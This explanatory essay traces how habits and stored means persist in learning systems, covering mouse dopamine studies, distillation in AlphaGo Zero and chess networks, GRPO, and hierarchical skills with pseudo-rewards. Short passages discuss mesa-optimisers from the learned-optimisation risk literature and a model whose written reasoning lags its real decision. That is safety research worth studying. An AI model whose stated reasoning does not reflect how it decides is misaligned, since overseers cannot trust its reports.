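The brain would need a teaching signal to learn by the second rule. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, is the best-known candidate for the first rule's teaching signal. Many dopamine neurons become more active after an unexpected reward and less active when an expected reward does not arrive, much like the error in TD learning. Bogacz predicted that the dopamine neurons serving the habit system would instead respond to movements, and less so as those movements became habitual.

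*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports such a signal in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and then chose a port on the left or right. Water was available on one side if the tones were mostly low and on the other if they were mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked reward. Dopamine in the tail, at the back of the striatum, rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to the outcome.

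The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed or turning angle did not explain this. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal again, as it should if the signal measures how unexpected an action is in a given situation. The signal did not change significantly when a mouse unexpectedly received 6 microlitres of water, or none, instead of the usual 2.

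To test whether this dopamine drives learning, the researchers used light to trigger its release on one side of the brain while mice were choosing, but only after sounds that called for a movement to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. They were no more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials themselves, so the dopamine wasn't just triggering the movement. The same stimulation had no such effect when it came as the mouse reached the side port and learned the outcome.

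The mice also didn't seem to like or dislike the stimulation. They neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it, and it didn't draw them to a port when they could choose freely, whereas stimulating the ventral striatum did. The signal in the tail of the striatum therefore strengthened a response to a sound without making anything attractive in itself.

### Learning what to repeat

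A system that only repeats past actions cannot discover which ones are worth taking. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, an agent with only this system never learned the task. It began by choosing left and right equally often, and repetition preserved that pattern. An agent with only a value-based system learned the task, and one with both systems learned it faster. The repetition system began to help once the value-based system was choosing the correct side fairly consistently.

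Control of behaviour also shifted between the systems. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect on the mice's choices early in training, but the effect grew consistently once they chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. The simulated agent reproduced this shift if its value-based action tendencies faded once it could fully predict rewards. By the end, its critic still stored accurate values, but the learned responses controlled its choices.

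Greenstreet and colleagues point out that such responses still reflect value in one sense, because the animal first repeated them in pursuit of reward. The habit is a stored solution to an old problem, and like the value of 9 stored at the key, it includes no record of where it came from. But the 9 is an estimate of future reward, so missing rewards can show that it is wrong, whereas a habit strength of 0.98 estimates only how likely the agent is to press, and each further press confirms it.

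Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in some of the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the action and threat signals. Their experiments changed the amount of water but didn't make water itself unappealing, as the classic lever experiments did with their rewards, so the link to those experiments comes from the models.

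### Missing dips in the dorsolateral striatum

Lesion studies tie habits most closely to a neighbouring region, the dorsolateral striatum, but the evidence for a pure repetition signal is weaker there. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*, recorded dopamine activity in the striatum while mice used smells to choose between two water ports. The activity followed the TD error fairly closely in all three regions, although they had expected the signals to differ between regions. Movement had a negligible effect on the activity in the dorsolateral striatum.

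In the other two regions, activity dipped when the reward was smaller than expected or didn't come at all, but these dips were largely missing in the dorsolateral striatum. Researchers think that dips weaken learned actions, so Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues propose that an action learned through this region could survive disappointing results. Any action that produced a tolerable outcome would keep getting stronger with repetition.

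Suppose a lever gives a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. A TD learner's stored value settles around 5, where positive and negative errors balance. If a learner ignores every negative error, its stored value climbs towards 10 instead, because each reward raises it and no failure lowers it. If the rewards then stop, the value stays near 10 however often the agent presses the lever. In our corridor, by contrast, an ordinary TD learner switched to the side door after five unrewarded trips.

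A number that can only rise is no longer an estimate of expected reward. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest instead treating what the region learns as a preference for an action. This is a compromise between the two accounts of habit, because reward starts the learning but the absence of reward doesn't undo it. Pauli et al. describe another compromise in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, where habit strength combines repetition with reward learning, and experience of stable conditions slows the reward learning.

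The missing dips are only suggestive, though. The dorsolateral recordings came from six mice, and the researchers did not test how the signal affected later learning. They also note that a larger disappointment, such as getting no reward in an easy task, might still produce a dip.

### Old actions and new routes

The two accounts make different predictions about an agent whose usual route is blocked. Suppose someone has removed the prize from our corridor, but the agent still stores a value of 9 for the key. A wall now blocks the usual way to the key, and the agent happens to reach the key through a side passage. With a learning rate of 0.5, the TD rule raises the value of the passage from 0 to half of 0.9 × 9, or 4.05. The agent now has a reason to use the passage again, although the prize is gone. Until experience corrects the key's stored value, the agent can use it to learn new ways to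 reach the key.

An agent with only a habit would have nothing comparable. Its habit of walking forward from the start would lead it into the wall. If it wandered into the side passage, its habit of taking that turn would grow a little, but no more than if the passage led to an empty room. The result it used to reach would not guide it towards a new route.

This kind of persistence is therefore closer to inertia than to the pursuit of an end, although in familiar surroundings the agent behaves as if it had a terminal value. Observers who watch it only there can't tell the difference without blocking the route or moving the key.

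The result of this test depends on what the agent repeats. If the habit is "step forward", a wall stops the agent. But if the habit is "fetch the key" and the agent has a flexible skill for doing so, it may get around the wall without valuing the key, because the habit only triggers the skill, which then finds the route.

Some psychologists doubt that habits are free of value. In *Control feedback as the motivational force behind habitual behavior*, Nafcha, Higgins and Eitam consider the possibility that people continue a habit because the behaviour has acquired "intrinsic" worth. They add that this explanation has to specify which motivational system gives the behaviour its worth and how the behaviour came to be rewarding. If the explanation is right, some habits do serve a present end, though it may differ from the original one. The mice's indifference to stimulation of the tail of the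 striatum is evidence against this explanation for the signal that Greenstreet and colleagues studied, but not for habits in general.

### From mice to artificial agents

These results come from mice choosing between two ports for water that arrived almost immediately. They show that repetition can train an action in at least one part of a mammal's brain, but the experiments didn't test long chains of means like the key and the door.

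Most reinforcement learning agents have no separate system that strengthens actions just because they are repeated. In an ordinary actor-critic agent, repeating an action doesn't strengthen it if the outcome matches the critic's prediction, and a worse outcome makes the action less likely. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run past the wall therefore came from reward, not from repetition. Training a network to imitate recorded actions is closer to the habit rule, because it makes those actions more likely whatever reward followed.

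A mouse keeps learning throughout its life, so each repetition can strengthen a habit. This cannot happen in an agent whose training ended at release. The language models in the goal-drift experiments behaved similarly when they continued patterns from their earlier text, but their weights did not change.

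## Training fast policies to imitate search and reasoning

To make slow systems fast, AI developers let a program search through possible moves or write out its reasoning, then train a network to give the same answers immediately. This kind of imitation is called distillation, with the slow procedure as the "teacher" and the network as the "student". The student can learn the teacher's conclusions without being able to detect when they are no longer correct.

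### The loop of search and imitation

A student that imitates a fixed teacher will seldom become much better than the teacher. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, get around this with expert iteration, a method in which teacher and student improve each other. Each round has three steps:

1. The current network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
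2. A tree search uses the network as a guide and picks a move for each position.
3. The network trains to predict the search's moves, and the improved network guides the next round of search.

Search examines one position closely, but its results don't carry over to other positions. The network can generalise to unsearched positions, and it is fast enough to direct the next search towards promising moves. Anthony and colleagues compare this to a human player whose intuition improves with study and makes further study more productive.

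The Go program AlphaGo Zero uses the same kind of loop (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Its network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Before each move in training, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, counts how often it tried each first move, and converts the counts into search probabilities, which it uses to choose its move. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the search probabilities, and its prediction towards the actual result of the game. The program started from random play, with no human games, and after three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 100–0. Its successor, AlphaZero, also reached superhuman strength in chess and shogi (*Policy Gradient Search*, 2019).

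### What the student copies

The part of AlphaGo Zero's training that concerns moves minimises this loss:

loss = − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and a training step changes each score in proportion to

π(a) − p(a)

If the teacher provides only its chosen move, π is 1 for that move and 0 for the rest. The update is then the chosen action minus the predicted action, which has the same form as the action prediction error in the habit rule.

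| Move | Network's probability | Search's probability | Change in score (proportional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A search may prefer move B to move A because A loses a piece five moves later, or because B wins by force. The policy's training update is identical in both cases. In Anthony and colleagues' experiments with the board game Hex, a search simulated 10,000 continuations, but the summary used for training was well under a kilobyte.

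Some training targets preserve more of a search's results than others. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the search's chosen moves and another on the share of simulations that went to each move. Both networks failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the first. The shares show how close the alternatives were, so training can give more weight to the decisions that matter most.

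A student can also learn a reason indirectly, by imitating moves that depend on it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero. In one position, the network advances a pawn to trap a white rook, but it doesn't do so if a certain white pawn is missing, so its choice depends on a feature that makes the trap work. A student can learn this by imitation if the feature varies in training and the teacher's moves vary with it. If every training position of this type had included the white pawn, copying the teacher's moves could not have taught the network that the pawn mattered.

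While the loop is running, each new search can correct what the network learned earlier. Suppose a planner in our corridor trains a student network to fetch the key, and someone then removes the prize. Once the planner's model includes the change, its searches stop favoring the key, and the student learns to stop fetching it. This correction doesn't happen if developers have already released the student without the planner.

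Corrections can also be slow during training. In one version of expert iteration, the network trains on the results of all rounds so far. This saves computation, but the network keeps imitating earlier, weaker searches. DreamerV2 had a similar problem when its replay buffer still contained rewards from before a change.

### How much search a network can replace

Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate a search's choices in 400,000 Hex positions. The network then played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network guided a search, the combination won 97% of games against the original search. By comparison, doubling the number of simulations in the original search produced a win rate of only 56%.

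Search still improves other programs a great deal. The Go ratings below come from Silver and colleagues, and the chess ratings come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The two games use separate rating scales, but on either one a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Network | Game | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
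| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (move probabilities) | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (move probabilities) | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Chess | 2,299 | 2,711 (its teacher, Stockfish) |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144. But if we take the ratings literally, the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program, which uses search.

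Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network to imitate Stockfish, a strong search program. They first used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. A network with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level but well below Stockfish. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it had clearly learned to evaluate positions it hadn't seen before.

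In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured where search makes the most difference. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, robot control and Go on a small board. In the table, 0% is the performance of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full program.

| Where the agent used full search | Median performance |
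|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Producing targets for the network to learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Search was mainly useful for training the network. Searching after training strongly improved performance only in Go and in swinging up a jointed pendulum. But the tasks in this comparison stayed the same after training, so the stored policies were unlikely to become outdated.

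Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents in unfamiliar mazes in a game similar to Pac-Man. Search with an accurate simulator helped somewhat, especially when the agents had trained on few mazes. Even with search, the agents did much worse than agents trained directly on the task.

One reason is that the search itself relied on stored values. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, an agent that looked one step ahead for every action and chose the one with the highest value did much worse than an agent that followed its learned policy. This happened even with a perfect simulator. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the stored values were least accurate for actions the policy rarely took.

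The amount of training also affects how much search a program needs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex programs of different sizes. On a 9 × 9 board, programs trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search, until almost no search remained. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same improvement, and suggests that search has an advantage because it has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

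Suppose a program takes 1 million units of computation to train and uses 15 units of search per move. Ten times as much training takes another 9 million units and reduces the search to 1 unit per move. This saves 14 units per move, so the savings exceed the extra training after about 643,000 moves. Developers who expect heavy use therefore have good reason to store more through training and search less. But if the rules changed every 500,000 moves and the program needed complete retraining each time, the extra training would always use more computation than it saved.

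*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the same choice for language models. Developers can spend a fixed budget on a larger model and more training data, or on longer deliberation and more attempts at each question.

### Where the teacher would have reconsidered

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning. Stockfish distinguishes a forced win in three moves from one in five, but the researchers recorded both as a 100% chance of winning. In one game, the network chose a move that led to a win in five when it could have won in three. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch to a different winning plan on the next turn and eventually draw the game. A program that searched again on each turn could work out which plan would win soonest.

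The values recorded in the training data did not distinguish faster wins from slower ones. If each move needed to win had reduced the recorded value by 1%, a win in three moves would have counted as 97.0% and a win in five as 95.1%, and the network could have learned to prefer the faster one.

A second problem came from the rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network's input included the current position but not the earlier ones, so it produced the same output each time a position came up, even when the repetition would turn a winning game into a draw. Stockfish also receives the previous moves, so it can avoid this.

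The researchers added a check for moves that would immediately cause such a draw. When the network's top five moves all had winning chances above 99%, they had Stockfish confirm this and choose one of the five. Both fixes brought back some of the calculation that distillation had removed. The network still couldn't plan ahead to prevent an opponent from forcing a repetition.

A student in our corridor could fail in similar ways. If it sees only the key and the closed door, it cannot tell that the prize is gone, so it fetches the key as before. If it can see the empty room, it has the information that would make a planner change its plan. Whether it responds correctly depends on how it generalises and whether its training included empty rooms.

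### Distilling written reasoning

Language models often do better on difficult questions when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, but this takes time and computation. A simple form of distillation uses the same model as both teacher and student. Developers have the model reason through many questions. They then train it to give the answers it reached consistently, without writing out the reasoning.

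Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, remove the reasoning gradually instead. To calculate 12 × 34, for example, their model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. Training then removes the intermediate steps piece by piece, starting with the earliest, until the model gives the answer directly.

GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy this way, and it answered 11 times faster than when it wrote out the steps. The same model got none right when it trained on questions and answers alone. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, which trains a network to predict the teacher's internal activity. That method achieved 10% accuracy on five-digit numbers, compared with 95% for gradual removal.

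The results were weaker on primary-school maths word problems. A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved 68% with written steps, 51% after the steps were gradually removed and 38% when trained on answers alone. GPT-2 Small still needed some of the steps for eleven-digit multiplication, but with the others removed it stayed above 70% accuracy at four times the speed.

The model can multiply numbers it hasn't seen before, so it must have learned a way to calculate the answer. This means distillation can preserve a procedure as well as its results. But the rules of multiplication never change, so this experiment doesn't test whether a student model detects that an old conclusion no longer applies.

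Suppose a teacher model handles refund requests by reading the shop's current policy. It compares the 30-day limit with a purchase made 12 days ago and approves the refund. A student model learns to make the same decisions directly from the requests. If the shop shortens the limit to 10 days, the teacher will refuse such a request, but a student that doesn't see the policy will keep approving it. Even a student that does see the policy may have learned to ignore it if the limit was always 30 days in training. If the training examples had different limits, the student would need to use the policy to match the teacher's decisions.

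Developers can also train the student to reproduce the reasoning itself. For instance, the smaller models that DeepSeek released with its reasoning model R1 in 2025 learned from R1's written solutions. A student trained this way can learn to check its work and revise its conclusions, though its answers will be longer. But copying the text of a check doesn't guarantee that the check affects the answer. In Okcu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B had usually settled on an action well before one appeared in its written reasoning.

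Some recent methods store the results of reasoning outside the network. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) summarises long solutions as short, reusable skills, which a model looks up when it receives a new question. This reduced reasoning and improved results on coding and mathematics tasks. *Program Distillation* (2026) turns a language model's abilities into ordinary programs that run without the model. People can read a written skill or a program and add a condition such as "check the current refund limit", which is much harder to do with a network's weights. If the limit changes, a program without that condition will apply the old one until someone edits it.

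### Reinforcement learning without a critic

Reasoning models also learn by trial and error, often without a critic to estimate the value of each step. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced to train a mathematics model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes several answers to the same question and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Each answer then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the others:

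advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate depends on how developers calculate the standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, the advantages here would be about +0.87 and −0.87.

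GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Suppose one of the correct answers restates the question, converts hours to minutes, multiplies, and then repeats the multiplication as a check. Only the conversion and the first multiplication were necessary. The table compares GRPO with an accurate critic, which would credit each step by how much it changed the chance of success.

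| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit with an accurate critic | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Convert the units | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1 |
| Multiply | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Multiply again | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

These errors partly cancel out over many questions. If the model restates the question equally often in correct and wrong answers, restating will get −1 about as often as +1. But if it tends to restate the question in the same attempts where it converts the units, restating will keep getting credit for the conversion.

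The credit can also be larger when success is rare. If only one of the four answers is correct, every step in it gets an advantage of about +1.73, including any that didn't help. If all four are correct, every advantage is 0, so GRPO no longer distinguishes useful steps from useless ones. A model that always answers correctly can therefore keep its habit of restating the question, however long training continues. Standard GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, which can help preserve such habits.

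Developers can reduce the problem by scoring individual steps. GRPO then gives each step the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. This assigns credit more precisely, but someone or something has to judge each step correctly.

GRPO stores only a tendency to restate the question or check the result, not a value for doing either. The tendency resembles a habit, although it comes from reward and not from repetition alone.

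### When training produces search

In Conjecture's terms, a planner is a direct optimiser because it works out a solution for the case at hand, while AlphaGo Zero's network without search is an amortised optimiser.

With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best solution to its problem, while an amortised optimiser would learn the best possible model of the solutions in its training data. In our corridor, if all of a student's training data come from before the prize disappeared, training on them for longer will only make the student more likely to fetch the key.

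Conjecture argues that amortised systems are probably safer overall, because they should behave in new situations much as they did before. This makes them less likely to change their behaviour suddenly, but more likely to keep using a means that is outdated. Conjecture expects advanced AI systems to be mainly amortised with some direct optimisation, though it is very uncertain about this.

Training might also produce a network that performs its own search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They expect search to arise when a system faces too many different situations for training to prepare it for each one. They expect stored rules of thumb instead when developers use far more computation to train the system than to run it, or when training penalises slow answers.

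They illustrate the second point with a simple model. Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has a total power of P and must prepare the system for N situations that each need a different policy. Building a system that can do x bits of its own search uses up f(x) of the training power. The total available for each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

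Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best choice of x depends on the number of situations:

| Number of situations | Stored in training, per situation | Found by the system's own search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With 10 situations, almost all the work goes into stored rules, and with 1,000 it all goes into building a system that can search. Hubinger and colleagues stress that this is a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The model also treats every situation as completely different, whereas Ruoss and colleagues' network plays well in new chess positions because those positions have much in common with old ones.

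Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays strongly without using a separate search program when choosing a move, but we can't tell from its strength alone whether it plans internally.

By the same reasoning, training a language model to answer without written steps should favour stored rules, since the model has less time to compute. Written steps let the model save intermediate results and return to them, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make search easier to learn.

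## Subgoals that carry their own reward

Planning takes less computation when an agent compares multi-step actions, such as "fetch the key" and "take the side door", instead of every sequence of movements. Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains these actions as separate skills and usually rewards the agent for reaching a skill's subgoal. Designers thus deliberately turn a means into an end, but only within one part of the agent.

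### Options and pseudo-reward

The standard form of such a skill is the option, a way of acting over a period of time developed in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). An option has a start condition, an internal policy and a stopping condition. For example, the option "fetch the key" might be available whenever the agent is in a room with a key. Its policy directs the agent to walk to the key and pick it up, and the option stops once the agent has the key. The agent can choose an option just as it chooses a single action.

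Ordinary reward trains this skill poorly. In our corridor, an agent that fetches the key perfectly but fails to open the door gets nothing. Designers therefore add a pseudo-reward for reaching the subgoal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, distinguishes the pseudo-reward from the environment's reward because it is internal to the agent. For example, *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network* (2025) uses a test task called DoorKey and defines options for having the key, opening the door and reaching the goal, each with its own reward.

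A higher level of the agent decides which skill to use. It learns a separate value for starting each skill, using only ordinary reward. If a skill starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in state s′, the update is

Q(s, skill) ← Q(s, skill) + α [ R + γᵏ V(s′) − Q(s, skill) ]

R is the discounted ordinary reward the agent collected while the skill ran, and V(s′) is the higher level's value for the state where the skill stopped. This is the TD rule applied to a whole skill instead of a single step.

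Corrections therefore reach distant states sooner. With a learning rate of 0.5, an ordinary TD learner took 101 trips to halve the stale value of a state 50 steps before the door. If a single skill covers those 50 steps, the higher level takes three trips.

Suppose the agent in our corridor gets a pseudo-reward of 10 for picking up the key, and the side door is still worth 5. The table gives the values at the start, before someone removes the prize and after the agent has fully learned of the change.

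| | With the prize | Without the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Value within the skill | 10 | 10 |
| Higher level's value for starting the skill | 8.1 | 0 |
| The same value with the pseudo-reward mixed in | 18.1 | 10 |

Within the skill, the key is still worth as much as before. The higher level stops using the skill because 0 is less than 5. But if the pseudo-reward had been added to the higher level's values, the agent would keep fetching the useless key no matter how much it learned.

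Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, warns that pseudo-rewards can "contaminate" the agent's values in this way. MAXQ prevents this by storing two sets of values for each skill. The set that includes the pseudo-reward determines how the skill behaves, while the higher level uses the set without it to decide whether the skill is worth starting.

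### Best for the skill and best overall

Even with separate values, a skill can reach its subgoal in a way that hurts performance on the rest of the task. Suppose the agent can pick up the key from either side of a long counter. The near side is closer to the start, but the far side is closer to the door. The skill gives a pseudo-reward of 1 on the step that reaches the key, and the prize behind the door is worth 10.

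| | Steps to the key | Steps from there to the door | Value within the skill | Value for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near side | 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 4.30 |
| Far side | 3 | 2 | 0.81 | 5.90 |

The skill learns to use the near side, which gets the key one step sooner but makes the whole trip three steps longer. The higher level can't correct this, because it can start the skill but not choose which side it uses.

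Dietterich calls a policy recursively optimal if each skill is the best possible given the other skills it uses. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. Here, reaching the key from the near side is recursively optimal, and reaching it from the far side is hierarchically optimal. The two can differ only if the skill can end in more than one state, so they would be the same if the agent could reach the key from only one square.

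A designer can fix the problem by making the pseudo-reward equal to the value of the state where the skill stops. That value is 5.31 on the near side and 8.1 on the far side. After discounting, these become 4.78 and 6.56, so the skill uses the far side. Dietterich makes the same point with a robot that can leave a room through two doors, one 2 steps from its goal and the other 6. But the designer has to guess the values of the stopping states in advance. An earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin revised the guesses automatically, but it had to solve the whole problem repeatedly, which could take as long as learning without skills.

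Dietterich accepts the weaker kind of optimality because it lets an agent learn a skill without regard to what comes next. In one example, a taxi uses the same navigation skill to collect a passenger and to deliver them. The skill is reusable because its training leaves out the reason for each trip. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that designers can give the skill some of this context, such as the final destination. The skill can then choose a suitable exit, but it has more cases to learn.

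Building a good overall policy just by perfecting each skill is also hard. According to *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), no known method for large problems with rare rewards can find the true value of the whole task by optimising each skill's value separately and adding up the results.

### An early system with neural networks

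*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes h-DQN, a system that uses neural networks for both levels. The upper network chooses a goal and learns from the environment's reward. The lower network chooses actions and learns only from pseudo-reward, which the agent receives when a built-in check confirms that it has reached the goal.

The first test of the approach used a simple row of six states and no neural networks. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. It then receives a reward of 1 if it has visited the sixth state, and 0.01 otherwise. Moving left always works, but moving right works only half the time. Visiting the sixth state brings no reward itself and is useful only because it raises the reward at the end.

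Ordinary Q-learning learned to go straight to the first state and receive 0.01. The two-level agent, which could choose any state as a goal, averaged about 0.13. An agent that always tried to move right until it reached the sixth state would succeed only one time in five, so the best possible average is about 0.21.

The full h-DQN system played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. DQN, an earlier deep learning agent, had scored 0, and the best previous system averaged 4.16. The lower network first practised reaching randomly chosen objects for about 2.3 million steps. After another 2 million steps of training both networks together, h-DQN often collected the key and opened a door, scoring about 400 points per episode.

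The upper network also learned to choose the key more often. But the game gives 100 points for the key and 300 for the door, so the key was partly rewarding in itself. The result from the row of six states is better evidence that a higher level can learn to choose a subgoal purely for what it leads to.

### Skills that keep the original reward

A skill trained only to reach its subgoal may also lose reward along the way. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a skill should keep collecting the original reward while it runs. When it stops, it also receives the estimated value of the state it has reached, plus a bonus for the subgoal. Using the estimated value automates what Dietterich's designer had to do by guesswork.

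The size of the bonus matters. Suppose the value after picking up the key is 9. The agent can reach the key in two steps through thorns, each with a reward of −1, or in four steps around them. The agent receives the stopping value on the last step.

| Bonus for the key | Through the thorns | Around the thorns | The skill's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | 6.56 | Around |
| 1 | 7.10 | 7.29 | Around |
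| 10 | 15.20 | 13.85 | Through |

Going around the thorns is better for the whole task, but any bonus above about 2.1 makes the skill go through them. This bonus is meant to influence what the skill does, unlike some bonuses that provably leave an agent's best policy unchanged.

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid with two rooms connected by a hallway. The agent started in one room and had to reach a goal in the other, and each step in a field between the start and the hallway gave a reward of −1. A plain skill for reaching the hallway took the shortest path, through the field, while the reward-respecting skill went around it. A planner found the best route much faster with a model of the reward-respecting skill than with single actions alone, but adding the plain skill slowed planning slightly.

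When the researchers raised the setting that controls the bonus from 1 to 100, the reward-respecting skill also took the shortest path through the field. At the original setting, if the skill started in the second room close to the goal, it went straight to the goal instead of back to the hallway, which was its subgoal.

They then compared four kinds of skill in a grid with four rooms, where moves went in the intended direction only two thirds of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting skills, followed by shortest-path skills. Eigenoptions, which an agent derives from the layout of its surroundings, came third, and option-critic skills, which an agent learns from the task's reward without separate subgoals, came last. Planning with single actions started slowly but eventually gave a slightly higher estimated value than any of these. The researchers caution that this difference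 may not be meaningful, because the estimates could exceed the true values. The grids were also small, and the researchers, not the agent, chose the hallways as subgoals.

Some newer agents find their own subgoals but don't build the original reward into their skills. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills from a representation containing no information about reward. Reward affects only the main network, which values the skills and decides when to use them. The paper's argument for this design is that methods based on reward have nothing to learn from when rewards are rare. That objection applies less to Sutton and colleagues' skills, since the bonus still gives them a goal, but their estimates of a state's value will contain little information until the agent has found some reward.

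*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) defines each subgoal by a few relevant features of a situation. Holding a key, for example, could be a subgoal wherever the agent stands. If a subgoal instead specifies every detail, the skill for reaching it is useful in only a few places, and the agent accumulates so many skills that they get in the way of earning reward. The skills learned from feature-based subgoals worked in more situations and sped up exploration in three image-based environments with rare rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge.

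### Subgoal signals in the brain

If people also learn in this hierarchical way, their brains should respond to setbacks in reaching a subgoal even when the overall goal is no further away. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a video game in which participants drove a truck to pick up a package and deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

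The researchers chose some of the new locations so that the jump took the package further from the truck without lengthening the whole journey. Suppose the package is 4 steps from the truck and 4 from the house, and it jumps to 6 steps from the truck and 2 from the house. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for delivery, the value of the whole task stays at 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. But the value of a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching the package falls from 0.66 to 0.53. An ordinary TD learner would register no error at the jump, but a hierarchical learner would register a negative error.

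In nine participants, these jumps produced an electrical response at the scalp similar to the one that follows disappointing outcomes. Jumps that left both distances unchanged served as the comparison, so the package's movement alone can't explain the difference. In a brain-scanning experiment with 30 other people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, increased with the predicted size of the error. In an experiment with 14 people, jumps that brought the package closer produced a matching response in the right nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, but not in the left.

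These results could also mean that people found it rewarding to reach the package. To check, the researchers had 22 participants choose between two packages. If reaching a package were rewarding in itself, people should have preferred the closer one. Their choices depended strongly on the length of the whole journey, but the distance to the package had no measurable effect. The participants' brains seem to have tracked progress towards the package, but reaching it doesn't seem to have been an end in itself when they made their choices.

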